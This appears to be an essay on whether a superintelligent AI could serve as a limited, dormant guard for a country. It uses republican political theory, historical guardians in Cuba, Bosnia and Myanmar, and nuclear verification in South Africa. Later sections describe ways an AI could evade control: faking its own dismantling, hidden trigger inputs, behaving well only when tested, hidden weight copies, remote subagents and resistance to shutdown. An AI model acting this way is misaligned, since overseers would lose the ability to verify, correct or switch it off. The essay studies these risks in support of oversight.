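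| Dismantling | No further loss from the AI | Ends the AI's domination, though others may replace it | No loss from the AI, though others may replace it |

Even an idle discretionary guard would interfere with people in some ways. Neyman's night watchman, for example, would ban rival AIs and resist unauthorised removal. On Berlin's account, losing these options reduces everyone's freedom, including that of people who never wanted to build an AI. Most people would lose little, and they might gain overall if the guard kept out a dictator who would take away many more options. Someone who equates freedom with non-interference therefore has good reason to ask how trustworthy the guard is. For a republican, a trustworthy guard is less dangerous than an untrustworthy one but dominates people just as much.

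If the AI limits itself, republicans will ask whether it could change its mind. Simpson notes that Pettit had earlier accepted a restraint inside the powerful agent's own mind only if it made the agent unable to act, as a phobia does. A promise to leave the courts alone would not meet that standard, but an AI might meet it by permanently destroying its own ability to do anything except close airports and run vaccine plants.

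Pettit's new paper helps to describe such a guard. He distinguishes agents that can make new plans for new situations from agents that can only follow plans they already have. A town council can make new plans, but the lifesavers it hires have only a few ready-made ones, for a swimmer with cramp or one swept out to sea, which don't enable them to run the town. But Pettit adds that the lifesavers would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. So a guard with only two abilities would still dominate people if it alone decided when to close the airports.

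A limit that people can enforce does much better by republican standards. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck" test for governments. Someone who loses by a decision, such as a woman who learns that the state will build a prison near her home, should have good reason to think it was bad luck and not ill will. A traveller stranded when a bound guard closes an airport could read the published conditions, see that the laboratories had confirmed an outbreak and challenge the closure in court. With a discretionary guard, she would have only its word that the closure was justified.

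People would also need to be able to change the conditions. If the AI wrote them before it stopped governing and nobody could amend them for forty years, they would restrain the AI without putting people in control of it. Lovett and Pettit report that some republicans require the affected person to exercise control, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by allies or well-designed laws. On the more permissive view, foreign governments could perhaps enforce the conditions on the country's behalf.

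Limits on a guard work only if someone else is strong enough to enforce them. A guard with decisive power could ignore them, so a republican can fully accept only a guard that has given up that power. This weaker guard might still be able to stop a small group with a virus, but it would have more trouble with an army or a rival superintelligence.

A sleeping guard that really cannot wake itself dominates nobody, but the people who can wake it may dominate everyone else. Simpson gives the example of a nuclear weapon that launches only if the president, the defence minister and the head of the general staff turn their keys at the same moment. None of them can launch it alone, but they can together. Nine people who share the guard's key, any six of whom can wake it, know each other and have a procedure to follow. They therefore meet Lovett and Pettit's requirement that a group can already act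 together. They dominate everyone else, at least within the limits of what the guard would do, unless citizens can dismiss or overrule them.

On Kolodny's view, this arrangement could be worse than leaving the AI in charge of itself, because the nine key-holders are people and can rank above their neighbours. Electing them for short terms would help. But taken literally, his theory implies that an AI could rule a country forever without subordinating anyone. This is hard to believe, and probably shows that his theory fits relations between people better than those between people and an AI. He does accept that being subject to an alien power can be objectionable in other ways.

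Dismantling the AI's power ends its domination, but does not by itself make people free. Pettit thinks people need laws to protect them from one another. If the AI was the only thing keeping the army out of politics, the generals might dominate the country once it left.

An override code that everyone had forgotten would be a smaller problem. Pettit holds that agents have a power to interfere only if they know they have it, so the code would give nobody power over others until someone found it.

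### Is a hidden guard better or worse?

Tegmark's "protector god" hides so that people feel in control of their lives. On Pettit's account, it dominates them as much as a known guard would, because people can be dominated without noticing. Someone who learns years later that another person had power over her can see that she was less free at the time than she thought.

Hiding the guard would make things worse on this account. The guard would have to fake its own dismantling, so people would vote on their defences, army and research laws with a false idea of what those choices involved. Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference, so the guard would be interfering in these choices for as long as the lie lasted, whereas a known guard can go a century without doing so. Anyone who defines freedom as non-interference should object too, since Berlin, as Pettit reads him, also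 thinks that deceiving people about their options restricts their choices.

Secrecy also removes any chance of control, since nobody can make demands of a guard they believe has gone.

The best case for hiding comes from Kolodny's theory. Even if the AI still counted as a superior, people who believed it had gone would not fear it, thank it or try to please it, so they would not submit to it. Sparrow's worry about pandering would also disappear. But these benefits depend on a lie, and people who discovered the lie might never trust another withdrawal.

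Pettit reports that Kolodny thinks a mistaken belief in someone's power can also subordinate people. If Kolodny's theory covered AIs, an AI that had dismantled itself could still subordinate people who suspected it was hiding.

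## What a standing rescuer does to the people it protects

Sparrow expected people to pander to a superintelligent AI. We can compare this prediction with how people have behaved under human guardians, though none of those guardians had decisive power and all had interests of their own.

Even an idle guard might change what people do by making them eager to please it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich, in *Man and His Government* (1963), called this the rule of anticipated reactions. People guess what a stronger party would reward or punish, and act on the guess before it acts. A member of the example country's parliament might drop a bill to fund AI research because she thinks the guard would dislike it. Even if the guard had no view on the bill, its power would have shaped the law, and a list of its interventions would not show this.

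People may take more risks because they expect rescue, which economists call moral hazard. They may also lose the skill to cope alone because they no longer practise it.

A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. If a guard publishes exactly what it will do, people have less reason to guess what it wants and flatter it, but they can also rely on it and neglect whatever it has promised to handle. Some reactions to an expected intervention are welcome. The guard's defenders hope, for example, that a group planning to build a virus will abandon the plan because it expects the guard to stop it.

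### Cuba: a rescue that both sides wanted

American troops occupied Cuba after the United States defeated Spain in 1898. In 1901 Congress set the terms for their departure in the Platt Amendment, which Cuba had to attach to its constitution. The National Archives' *Platt Amendment (1903)* describes the amendment as an attempt to protect Cuba's independence from foreign powers that also permitted extensive American involvement in Cuba's own affairs. The United States could intervene to preserve Cuban independence, or to maintain a government able to protect life, property and liberty. These conditions made it a bound backstop on paper, but it alone judged whether they were met, so it had most of the freedom of a discretionary one.

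Cuba's first government took office in May 1902. In 1905 President Tomás Estrada Palma and his party rigged the election, and in August 1906 the opposition Liberals revolted. Both sides then looked to the United States for help. The government expected American troops to put down the revolt, while the rebels hoped the Americans would hold and supervise new elections. The rebels could also make intervention more likely by threatening foreign-owned sugar estates, since the United States had reserved the right to intervene when a Cuban government could not protect property.

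President Theodore Roosevelt did not want to intervene and sent two officials, William Taft and Robert Bacon, to negotiate. They proposed that Estrada Palma stay in office while others elected in the disputed vote stepped down. Estrada Palma refused and resigned, leaving Cuba without a government. Taft took charge in late September, and the United States ran the country until January 1909, when José Miguel Gómez, the Liberal candidate defeated in 1905, became president. The Liberals revolted again after another disputed election in 1917, but this time the United States backed the government.

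Each side could reasonably have preferred intervention to a deal. Suppose they could have negotiated an equal share of power, but each believed it had a 70 per cent chance of getting all of it if the Americans came. Both would have turned down the deal, although their estimates could not both have been right. A guard could prevent this by making its decision easy to predict, but then the side it was going to favour would have no reason to compromise.

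The Platt Amendment may not have caused the revolt, since losers of rigged elections have often taken up arms in countries with no guardian. The United States was also hardly neutral. According to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Platt Amendment*, President McKinley and other Republican leaders doubted that the Cuban rebels would protect American economic interests. Even if a benevolent AI had no such interests, each side would still have an incentive to provoke a crisis if it expected the AI to decide in its favour.

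The incentive to appeal to the guard depends on what it is willing to decide. A guard that acts only against engineered diseases has little to offer either side in an election dispute, but one that also acts against tyranny would draw appeals from both. The American Foreign Relations' *Loans and Debt Resolution* records that the United States used its right to intervene in Cuba from time to time until the two countries abolished it in 1934.

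### Bosnia: an emergency power that became routine

The Dayton Agreement ended the Bosnian war in 1995 and created a High Representative, a foreign diplomat to oversee the civilian side of the peace. At first he could only mediate, while armed groups still terrorised parts of the country and local leaders stopped refugees from going home. At a conference in Bonn in December 1997, the governments and organisations supervising the peace welcomed his intention to make binding decisions. Under these "Bonn powers" he could impose laws and dismiss elected officials. BiH Dayton Project's *The Illegality of the Bonn Powers* (2022), a brief against the powers, quotes Carlos Westendorp, the High Representative at the time, admitting that the method "was not very legal".

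*The EU in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Szewczyk, 2010), a paper for the European Union's security research institute, counts 895 decisions under these powers from 1997 to 2009, including 183 removals and suspensions from office. Only one decision dates from 1997, and the table gives the counts for later years.

| Years | Decisions | Average per year | Who was in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | 259 | 65 | Westendorp, then Wolfgang Petritsch |
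| 2002–2005 | 498 | 125 | Mostly Paddy Ashdown |
| 2006–2009 | 137 | 34 | Ashdown's successors, while governments planned to close the office |

Bosnia's High Representatives used their powers most in 2004, nine years after the war ended. Knaus and Martin's *Travails of the European Raj* (2003) had already argued that they kept finding new problems to justify those powers. At first the emergency was hate-filled broadcasting and paramilitary violence. Later it was corruption, and by 2003 it included poor tax collection and excessive regulation of business. The day after the November 2000 election, in which parties favoured by Western governments did well, the office imposed ten laws on subjects as ordinary as weights and measures.

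Some behaviour that Knaus and Martin describe fits Friedrich's rule. In May 2002 the office suspended ten judges, a prosecutor and a deputy justice minister. When it then made all the country's judges and prosecutors reapply for their jobs, hardly any objected in public.

Silence is hard to interpret, though. Perry (2003), in *Bosnia, an Intellectual Raj*, replied to Knaus and Martin that the lack of protest against imposed laws and dismissals suggested that most Bosnians tacitly agreed with these measures. That may be true of the general public, which had little to fear from the High Representative, but it is less convincing for judges who had just watched him suspend their colleagues. If nobody in the example country ever complained about the guard, it would be similarly unclear whether people approved of it or were afraid to object.

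The evidence is clearer that politicians left difficult work to the High Representative. Knaus and Martin report that after the 2000 election, important parties in the new coalition would form a government only if his office took charge of some of the most controversial economic and social policies, and one party put this demand in writing. Ashdown told parliament in 2002, "The more you reform, the less I will have to." He meant this as encouragement, but a politician who wanted a painful reform without the blame could do nothing and let the High Representative impose it.

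The same thing seems to have happened more than twenty years later. Verfassungsblog (2024) reports that Christian Schmidt, High Representative since 2021, gave parliament ten days to adopt changes to the election rules. Members did not take the deadline seriously, and in March 2024 he imposed the changes himself. Ten days was too short for a serious debate, so this is weaker evidence of dependence than the coalition's demands in 2000.

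Szewczyk defends the powers as generally legitimate but criticises some of the decisions, especially economic ones. In his best example, Nikola Poplasen, the president of Bosnia's Serb entity, refused for nearly six months to nominate a prime minister who had majority support in the assembly. Westendorp dismissed him in March 1999, which helped an elected majority to govern. Szewczyk also cites a 2009 poll in which about 60 per cent of Bosniaks and Croats thought the office was still necessary, although 63 per cent of Serbs disagreed. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, wrote in 2005 that the use of the powers had benefited Bosnia and its citizens. Dipublico's *The High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina* quotes this opinion, although the paper itself is highly critical of the powers' legal basis.

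Bosnia's leaders did not become noticeably better at agreeing with one another when the High Representative stepped back, which suggests that the expectation of rescue was not the main reason for their deadlock. In June 2006 the supervising governments announced that they would close the office within a year. They dropped the plan eight months later because the political situation was deteriorating, but the number of decisions the office made still fell to 12 in 2008. Kosovo 2.0 found that during the 2010s the office had gone five years without a decision that affected people's lives, and that the last one had lifted old bans on officials.

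This counts against the simplest version of Knaus and Martin's argument, but not decisively. The powers remained in force, so a party could still hope that the High Representative would use them again, and from 2021 he did. Bosnia's constitution also gives representatives of each main ethnic group a veto, which would make deadlock likely even without a foreign rescuer. The written demand from the coalition party shows that some politicians relied on rescue, but nobody has shown how much of the deadlock came from that reliance.

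Schmidt announced his resignation as high representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina in May 2026. He told the Security Council that "Stability should not be mistaken for institutional health" (Aydogan 2026, *UN's high representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina announces resignation*). Two of his predecessors doubt that the office is still worth having. Carl Bildt says it is not useful after thirty years (tportal, *Schmidt potvrdio ostavku, Dodik likuje*), and Petritsch, who made heavy use of its powers, also questions it (Ferstl 2026, *Bosnien bald ohne Schiedsrichter?*). France, Germany and Britain want to keep the office and all its powers, according to Katić (*Diplomatska ofanziva Evrope u BiH uoči izbora visokog predstavnika*).

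After Bosnia's elections in October 2026, the supervising governments still had not agreed on a new High Representative. N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms* reports that Crishock, an American diplomat, will exercise the full mandate until they choose one.

The office is supposed to close once Bosnia has met five objectives and two conditions that the governments set in 2008. Crishock's latest report to the Security Council found no progress on them, according to 24 Chasa's *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина*. The Serb leaders who most want the office gone also oppose a stronger central state, which meeting the conditions would help to build. In West Germany, those who wanted the Allies' reserved right gone could pass the laws that ended it. A guard that promises to leave when people are ready should therefore check whether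 those who want it to leave would also welcome what it counts as readiness.

The High Representative was much weaker than an AI with decisive power would be. When Westendorp removed the Serb politician Dragan Čavić from his assembly seat in 1998, Čavić kept it, and the ban ended within a year. He later became president of the Serb entity. People might flatter an AI more because they could not defy it as Čavić defied Westendorp. On the other hand, the High Representative could intervene in almost any part of government. If a guard had no authority over taxes or the courts, politicians could not ask it to make unpopular decisions about either.

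### Myanmar: when the guardian causes the emergency

Myanmar's army wrote reserved powers for itself into the 2008 constitution before allowing a partly civilian government. The commander-in-chief appointed a quarter of parliament's members and chose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. Constitutional amendments needed more than three-quarters of the votes in parliament, so the army's appointees could block them. In an emergency that threatened the country's unity or sovereignty, the president could transfer all state power to the commander-in-chief.

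Aung San Suu Kyi's party, the National League for Democracy, won the 2015 election and governed alongside the army for five years. In December 2019 she went to The Hague to defend Myanmar against the charge that its army had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Some observers thought she was trying to avoid a confrontation with the generals. Others thought she agreed with them, or was appealing to voters who did. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a politician sides with an army to avoid provoking it or because she agrees with it, even when she is watched as closely as Aung San Suu Kyi was.

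Suu Kyi's party tried in early 2020 to reduce the army's share of seats, but the army's members blocked the main changes. The party then won the November election by a landslide. The army alleged massive fraud, which the election commission denied. On 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested Suu Kyi and the president. A vice-president whom the army had nominated became acting president, declared an emergency and handed power to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. The constitution allowed an emergency to last a year, normally with up to two six-month extensions. The generals kept extending this one until July 2025, during a civil war that their coup had started.

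In Cuba and Bosnia, people had some reason to want the guardian's help, but in Myanmar the guardian created the disaster and used its reserved powers to make its actions look lawful. The army could take power only after an emergency was declared, but it controlled the official who declared one, so this requirement restrained it very little. The same requirement would do little to restrain an AI that could confirm its own claims of an emergency.

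The Myanmar army's coup is poor evidence about an AI that people know to be benevolent, because the army never was. It had ruled for most of the previous half-century, owned large businesses and feared prosecution. The coup is much more relevant to an AI that only appears benevolent, because the civilian government spent five years accommodating the army and was overthrown anyway.

### What insured banks do with their safety

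All three stories are about guardians that intervened, so they are an unrepresentative sample. Historians and journalists write more about coups and occupations than about an unused power that kept the peace for forty years and then lapsed, and no one can know whether the High Representative prevented a second Bosnian war. Comparing many protected and unprotected places, including those where nothing dramatic happened, would help show whether protection makes people careless.

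Deposit insurance, a promise to repay savers if their bank fails, works like a standing rescuer. Savers who trust it have no reason to withdraw all their money at a rumour, so the insurance can save a sound bank from collapse. But they also have less reason to ask what the bank does with their money, so the bank can take bigger risks without losing customers.

*Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2002) compared 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that banking crises were more likely in those with explicit deposit insurance. The effect was larger where the insurance covered more and where the government, rather than the banks, ran the scheme. It was smaller in countries with good institutions. The result held when the economists tried to correct for the possibility that countries with shaky banks were more likely to choose insurance.

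Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu (2014), in *How does deposit insurance affect bank risk?*, compared the years before the 2008 financial crisis with the crisis itself. In the calm years, banks in countries with generous deposit insurance took more risk, and their banking systems were less stable. During the crisis, countries with deposit insurance had less risky banks and more stable systems. Over the whole period, the harm in calm years outweighed the benefit in the crisis, although good supervision reduced the harm.

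We can learn little from that overall balance about a guard against extinction, because extinction is so much worse than a banking crisis. The pattern is more useful, since it suggests that a guard could make emergencies more frequent but less deadly.

Some made-up numbers show when this would be a good bargain. Suppose the annual hazard without a guard is 0.2 per cent. With a guard, people become careless and start three times as many potential catastrophes, but the guard stops nine out of ten. The hazard falls to 0.06 per cent:

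0.2% × 3 × 0.1 = 0.06%

While this guard is in place, carelessness would cancel its benefit only if people started ten times as many catastrophes. The danger is greater once the guard leaves. If people remain just as careless, the hazard rises to 0.6 per cent a year, three times what it would have been if they had never had a guard. After forty years of protection, about fourteen years at that level would cancel the guard's entire benefit. A temporary guard therefore needs to make people more careful before it leaves, for example by withdrawing from one danger at a time.

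A banker who gambles with insured deposits keeps the profit if he wins, whereas nobody profits from extinction. But a laboratory that skips its safety checks saves money and would suffer only a tiny part of the harm from a pandemic, so it has a reason to be careless whether or not an AI stands guard. The AI would probably do more harm by reassuring the voters and inspectors who would otherwise force the laboratory to be careful.

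Central banks have sometimes refused to say which banks they would rescue, so that no bank could count on it. A benevolent AI would find it hard to create the same doubt, because everyone would know that it would not let people die to teach them a lesson. The economist James Buchanan called this problem the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. A bound guard can avoid it if its makers leave some dangers off its list and people believe that it cannot act against those dangers. The country would then have a strong reason to prepare for them, but it would not have the guard's help if its preparations failed.

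### Skill after the help stops

People who are as careful as ever may still become less able to cope. The best-known evidence that AI can have this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

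Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025. They compared examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI system and in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives these details in its section on skill retention after exposure to AI.

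This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The review mentions seasonal changes, longer-term trends and differences between patients. Counting the examinations done with AI, the centres were also busier in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may just have paid less attention when the marks on the screen were missing. That would be easier to correct, but the doctors would still have missed growths.

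The review found no other direct study of doctors losing skill in this way. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, another review from 2026, treats the loss as possible and notes that AI clearly helps doctors find more growths while they are using it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a prospective trial of doctors with different levels of experience. Its measurements were planned in advance, which is a better way to study the question than going back through old records.

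AI may also teach people. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently than doctors who had trained without it. Like the Polish study, theirs used past records, but it included only six doctors, so the evidence is even weaker. The two findings are compatible, since a beginner might learn what a growth looks like from the marks on the screen, while an expert might search less hard because the marks are there.

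A dormant guard would affect skill differently from an AI that doctors use every day. In the example country, most of the loss of skill would have happened during the thirty years when the AI governed, before anyone decided whether to keep a guard. Afterwards the engineers would run the power grid every day and get better at it, whether or not a guard was watching. The health ministry would also get better at most of its work, including handling ordinary flu seasons.

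If the guard always took over when an engineered outbreak began, the ministry would get no practice at stopping one, but it would get little practice without a guard either, because such outbreaks are rare and people might not survive the first one. So a guard deprives the ministry of less experience here than the colonoscopy study might suggest. It could even give the ministry practice by letting it try first and taking over only when waiting longer would be too dangerous. Afterward, the guard could share its records so the epidemiologists could see which early signs they had missed.

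## Can the AI bind or dismantle itself in a way people can check?

The hardest case for a bound guard is a catastrophe just outside its terms. Suppose a researcher in the example country unknowingly carries a virus out of a laboratory. The virus came from a bat cave, but it is as deadly as anything an attacker could design. The guard may act only if three laboratories confirm an engineered pathogen, and all three correctly report a natural one. The health ministry is losing control. The guard can see that closing the airports tonight would probably save the country, and that next week will be too late.

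If the guard closes the airports, people learn that it keeps to its limits only while it agrees with them. If it waits, most people may die because of one adjective in its rules. Better drafting would cover this virus, but some disaster can still fall just outside whatever limits the drafters set.

### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose only a promise restrains the guard. The guard takes promises seriously, but a benevolent AI would hardly care more about its word than about millions of lives. People keep promises they would rather break partly because they will need to be trusted later. That reason disappears if humanity goes extinct, because nobody would be left to trust the guard. Its promise is therefore weakest in the emergencies that matter most.

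The guard might not admit to breaking its word. It could argue that the drafters plainly meant any deadly virus, and it might be right. But an AI clever enough to govern a country could find an equally good argument for almost any intervention.

The reason to bind the guard is that people cannot tell whether it is right. A guard that was mistaken or lying could give them the same explanation as one that was right. Ulysses had a different reason for having his crew tie him to the mast, which was that he expected the Sirens' song to ruin his judgement. The guard has less reason to distrust itself, since on the night of the outbreak it knows far more than the drafters did.

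A far-sighted AI might foresee that an emergency would tempt it to break its word and resolve to keep it anyway, because limits that give way under pressure are not worth having. But for decades it would behave exactly like an AI without that resolve, and people would find out which one they had only when an emergency came.

### Four stronger bindings

One remedy is for the guard to rewrite its goals before withdrawing, so that keeping to its terms matters more to it than any outcome. The bat virus would then not tempt it to break those terms. But people trusted the AI because it cared about them, and this change would make it care less. They would also struggle to confirm the change. Conitzer warns that imperfect training may produce a system that appears to pursue the right objective but fails to do so outside the situations its makers tested. The new goal also might not last. Goldstein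 and Robinson point out that people's basic desires sometimes change, on a whim or on purpose, and that an AI's might too.

The AI could instead freeze its design, so that it never learned or updated itself. Inspectors would keep a digital fingerprint of its software, a short number computed from the whole file. In practice, any change to the file changes the number. Inspectors would recompute it each year to check whether the software had changed, but this would not tell them what the software would do about the bat virus.

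Giving up the means to act is easier to check, because engineers can search a substation for override codes without understanding the AI. If the guard controls only the airports and the vaccine plants, it cannot send robots to arrest a judge, even if it tried to. But limiting the guard's powers doesn't control when it uses them. Responding to the bat virus requires closing airports, so the guard must keep that power and could use it when its terms don't allow it. It might also persuade people to give back some of the powers it had surrendered.

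The last option is to give other people a veto. The airports could reject any closure order that lacks digital signatures from six of the nine key-holders described earlier. A digital signature is a code that only someone with a secret number can produce but anyone can check, so the airports would not have to trust the guard about who had agreed. When the bat virus appeared, the guard would telephone the key-holders, explain the problem and ask for their signatures. This handles the case better than the other bindings because people can relax terms that turn out to be foolish. It fails if the key-holders are dead or if the guard deceives them.

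A veto also works only if the guard has already given up the means to get round it, such as the ability to seize the airports by force. Combining a veto with giving up those means looks like the most promising way to bind a guard, though it leaves the guard without decisive power. Outsiders can check much of this arrangement by examining equipment they understand.

### A guard that stands still

A frozen guard also gets weaker every year compared with everything around it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. By November 2026, Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, neither of which was in that ranking,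 according to its *Our latest work*.

The seven-week figure shows how short a lead can be when several well-funded companies compete, but a model can still be useful after it loses the lead. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the steps between leaders have become smaller, and that GPT-4 led for so long partly because rivals needed time to match an unusually strong model. A departing AI might also have the power to stop its competitors, which none of these models had.

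For a frozen guard, how fast the whole field improves matters more than how often the lead changes. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose the departing AI started 100 points ahead of anything people could build, about four times the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, and its GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026. At that rate, people would have an AI that matched the guard in about seven years, long before the guard's forty-year authority ended.

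This is only an illustration. Nobody knows whether the index would mean anything that far up the scale, and people who had relied on an AI for thirty years might progress much more slowly. But an attacker doesn't have to match the guard at everything, and might succeed just by being better at breaking into computers.

The guard could keep up by improving itself, as Neyman's night watchman would, or it could hold everyone else back. If it improves itself, its software no longer matches the inspectors' fingerprint, and they have to start checking again. If checking a version took two years and the guard needed a new one every year, the inspectors would only ever approve versions it had already replaced. If the guard holds others back instead, it can keep its design, but it is hardly dormant.

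An outclassed guard is also dangerous because a stronger AI might take control of any equipment the guard can still operate. A guard that neither improves nor restrains others therefore needs an end date well before anyone is likely to overtake it. People who still wanted protection could then build a newer guard, check it and give it a short term too.

### Checking a guard that does nothing

Inspectors need to know that a dormant AI will do only what its terms allow. Its record is little help, because a treacherous AI can stay inactive for decades just as an honest one can.

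Tests help only if the inspectors try the right situation. Suppose someone has hidden an instruction in the guard that takes effect when it receives a particular 20-digit number. Inspectors who tried a million numbers a second would need about three million years to try them all. The guard might also realise it was being tested. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes how a language model might reason that its designers will shut it down if they catch it behaving badly, and so give them the output they want.

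Inspectors would learn more by studying how the software works, if they could understand it. But anyone who understood it well enough to approve it might also learn how to build another, or how to defeat this one. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States and Russia explored how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could verify cuts in their weapons material without learning how the weapons were made. Engineers tested "information barriers", machines designed to examine secret material and show the inspectors only the result.

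The participants declared this work a success but never used it. Kelley (2023) explains in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the risk of leaking weapon designs to inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons seemed too great. An information barrier for an AI guard would have a further weakness, because people would have to trust the machine that announced the result, and the AI may have helped design that machine.

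A guard's connections are easier to check than its intentions. If it sits in one building with a single cable to the outside, inspectors can record everything that passes through the cable. They can also measure the building's electricity use, since heavy use would suggest that a supposedly dormant guard is active. These checks don't reveal the guard's plans, but they can limit what it does before anyone notices.

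### Proving that nothing is left

Dismantling creates the opposite problem, because inspectors have to show that something does not exist. They would have to look for copies of the AI, other systems it had produced, and knowledge that would let someone rebuild it.

Computer scientists can certify one small part of an AI's dismantling, the erasure of a device's memory. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposes filling the entire memory with random data, then having the device return a result that it can compute only with all of that data. Random data cannot be compressed, so a correct result shows that the device has no room left for its old contents. The inspector must know exactly how much memory the device has and prevent it from using another machine during the test.

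Even a perfect test of this kind covers only the machine tested, and the AI could have copies elsewhere. A model's learned numbers, called its weights, can be copied like any other file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. The departing AI might be far larger and need more disks, but it would have had thirty years to hide them.

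Systems that the AI produced are harder to define, let alone find. Engineers can train a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model may acquire many of the same abilities without containing any of the original file. In the example country, the AI may have written the software for every hospital and power station. Inspectors would have to decide which programs were ordinary tools and which could act on the AI's behalf. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* gives one definition of safe shutdown that requires the AI to have created no remote subagents, meaning other systems that keep working for it elsewhere, but concedes that this may be difficult to measure in practice.

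### What inspectors could prove in South Africa

South Africa offers the closest precedent for inspecting a dismantling after it has happened. It built seven nuclear devices and had secretly taken them apart by 1991. That year it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. The list did not mention the weapons, and the treaty did not require it to. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme to the public and invited the IAEA and its inspectors to see what remained.

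| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1991 | South Africa declares its nuclear material but not its former weapons |
| 1992 | Inspectors report discrepancies at two uranium enrichment plants |
| 1993 | South Africa discloses the weapons programme |
| 1995 | The IAEA finishes verifying the 1991 declaration |
| 2004 | The IAEA ends its special monitoring of former weapons sites and equipment |
| 2010 | The IAEA first concludes that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use or accounted for |

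A declaration can be accurate but incomplete. In an oral history from PNNL, an American national laboratory, former inspectors recall that they also wanted assurance that South Africa's declaration was complete. To look for omissions, they could use physics to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the country's plants could have produced, then compare that with the amount declared.

The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chapter by Olli Heinonen, describes how inspectors reported "apparent discrepancies" in the country's uranium balances in September 1992, six months before de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme. After the disclosure, they included the uranium that had gone into the weapons, and by September 1993 the figures for the pilot plant were consistent. Their work on the country's low-enriched uranium continued.

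The weapons were harder to check than the uranium because South Africa had also destroyed most of the records. *South Africa* (2023), an archived notice about the inspections, reports that the country claimed to have destroyed even the drawings and computer software. Destroying the records made the bombs harder to rebuild but also made the dismantling harder to prove. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who investigated the claim for the IAEA, concludes that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have had a chance to analyse it thoroughly.

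A departing AI would face a worse version of the same difficulty. Its records of how many copies it had made might also include how to make another. The AI could destroy the records after inspectors had studied them, but the inspectors would still know what was in them. Perhaps each team of inspectors could see only a part too small to be useful alone, though the teams would then have to trust one another's findings.

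South Africa cooperated well and granted every request for a visit, although both sides had agreed that the inspectors would not investigate foreign suppliers or the military systems meant to deliver the bombs. But Kelley reports that in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its files on the day-to-day work, and that when some of them turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them. If people in the example country began to wonder after sixty years whether the AI had really gone, they would need records of how their grandparents had checked.

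Even a careful inspection may not settle the matter politically. Hansard (1995) records that in February 1995 a British member of parliament asked the government to seek an investigation into whether South Africa had hidden warheads. The government replied that the IAEA had already confirmed the country's status. In the far more serious case of Iraq, inspectors could thoroughly document by 2003 that the country had no nuclear programme, but an American-led coalition still invaded.

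Nuclear accounting works because uranium is scarce and cannot be in two places at once. Copying an AI's files leaves the originals unchanged, so an inspector would find nothing missing. South Africa was also weaker than the countries that doubted it, and it wanted their acceptance. An AI with decisive power would need nobody's acceptance and could presumably mislead any inspector.

Inspectors could still watch the hardware. A copy on a disk can't do anything until someone runs it, and running a superintelligence would probably take many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under inspection, and people could likewise keep their data centres and monitor what runs in them. This wouldn't prove that every copy was gone, but it might reveal an attempt to use one. Monitoring would become less reliable as better chips let a copy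 run on less hardware.

### Giving an AI the goal of being switched off

All this checking would matter less if the AI had no wish to survive, but such an AI is surprisingly hard to build. *The Shutdown Problem* considers how to build an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise does its job well. It proves that AIs meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they must give something up to do so.

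The basic difficulty is keeping an AI indifferent to being shut down. Suppose an AI doesn't mind whether it stops today or runs for another year. If the extra year becomes slightly more attractive, the AI has a reason to protect itself, and if it becomes slightly less attractive, the AI has a reason to press the shutdown button. The same paper shows that a more patient AI will give up more to control the button, which is a problem for a guard because its main task is to wait.

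*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the assumptions behind the problem need further defence before they can support fears of human extinction. It also argues that developers should find out how far AIs resist shutdown before giving up useful abilities to prevent that resistance.

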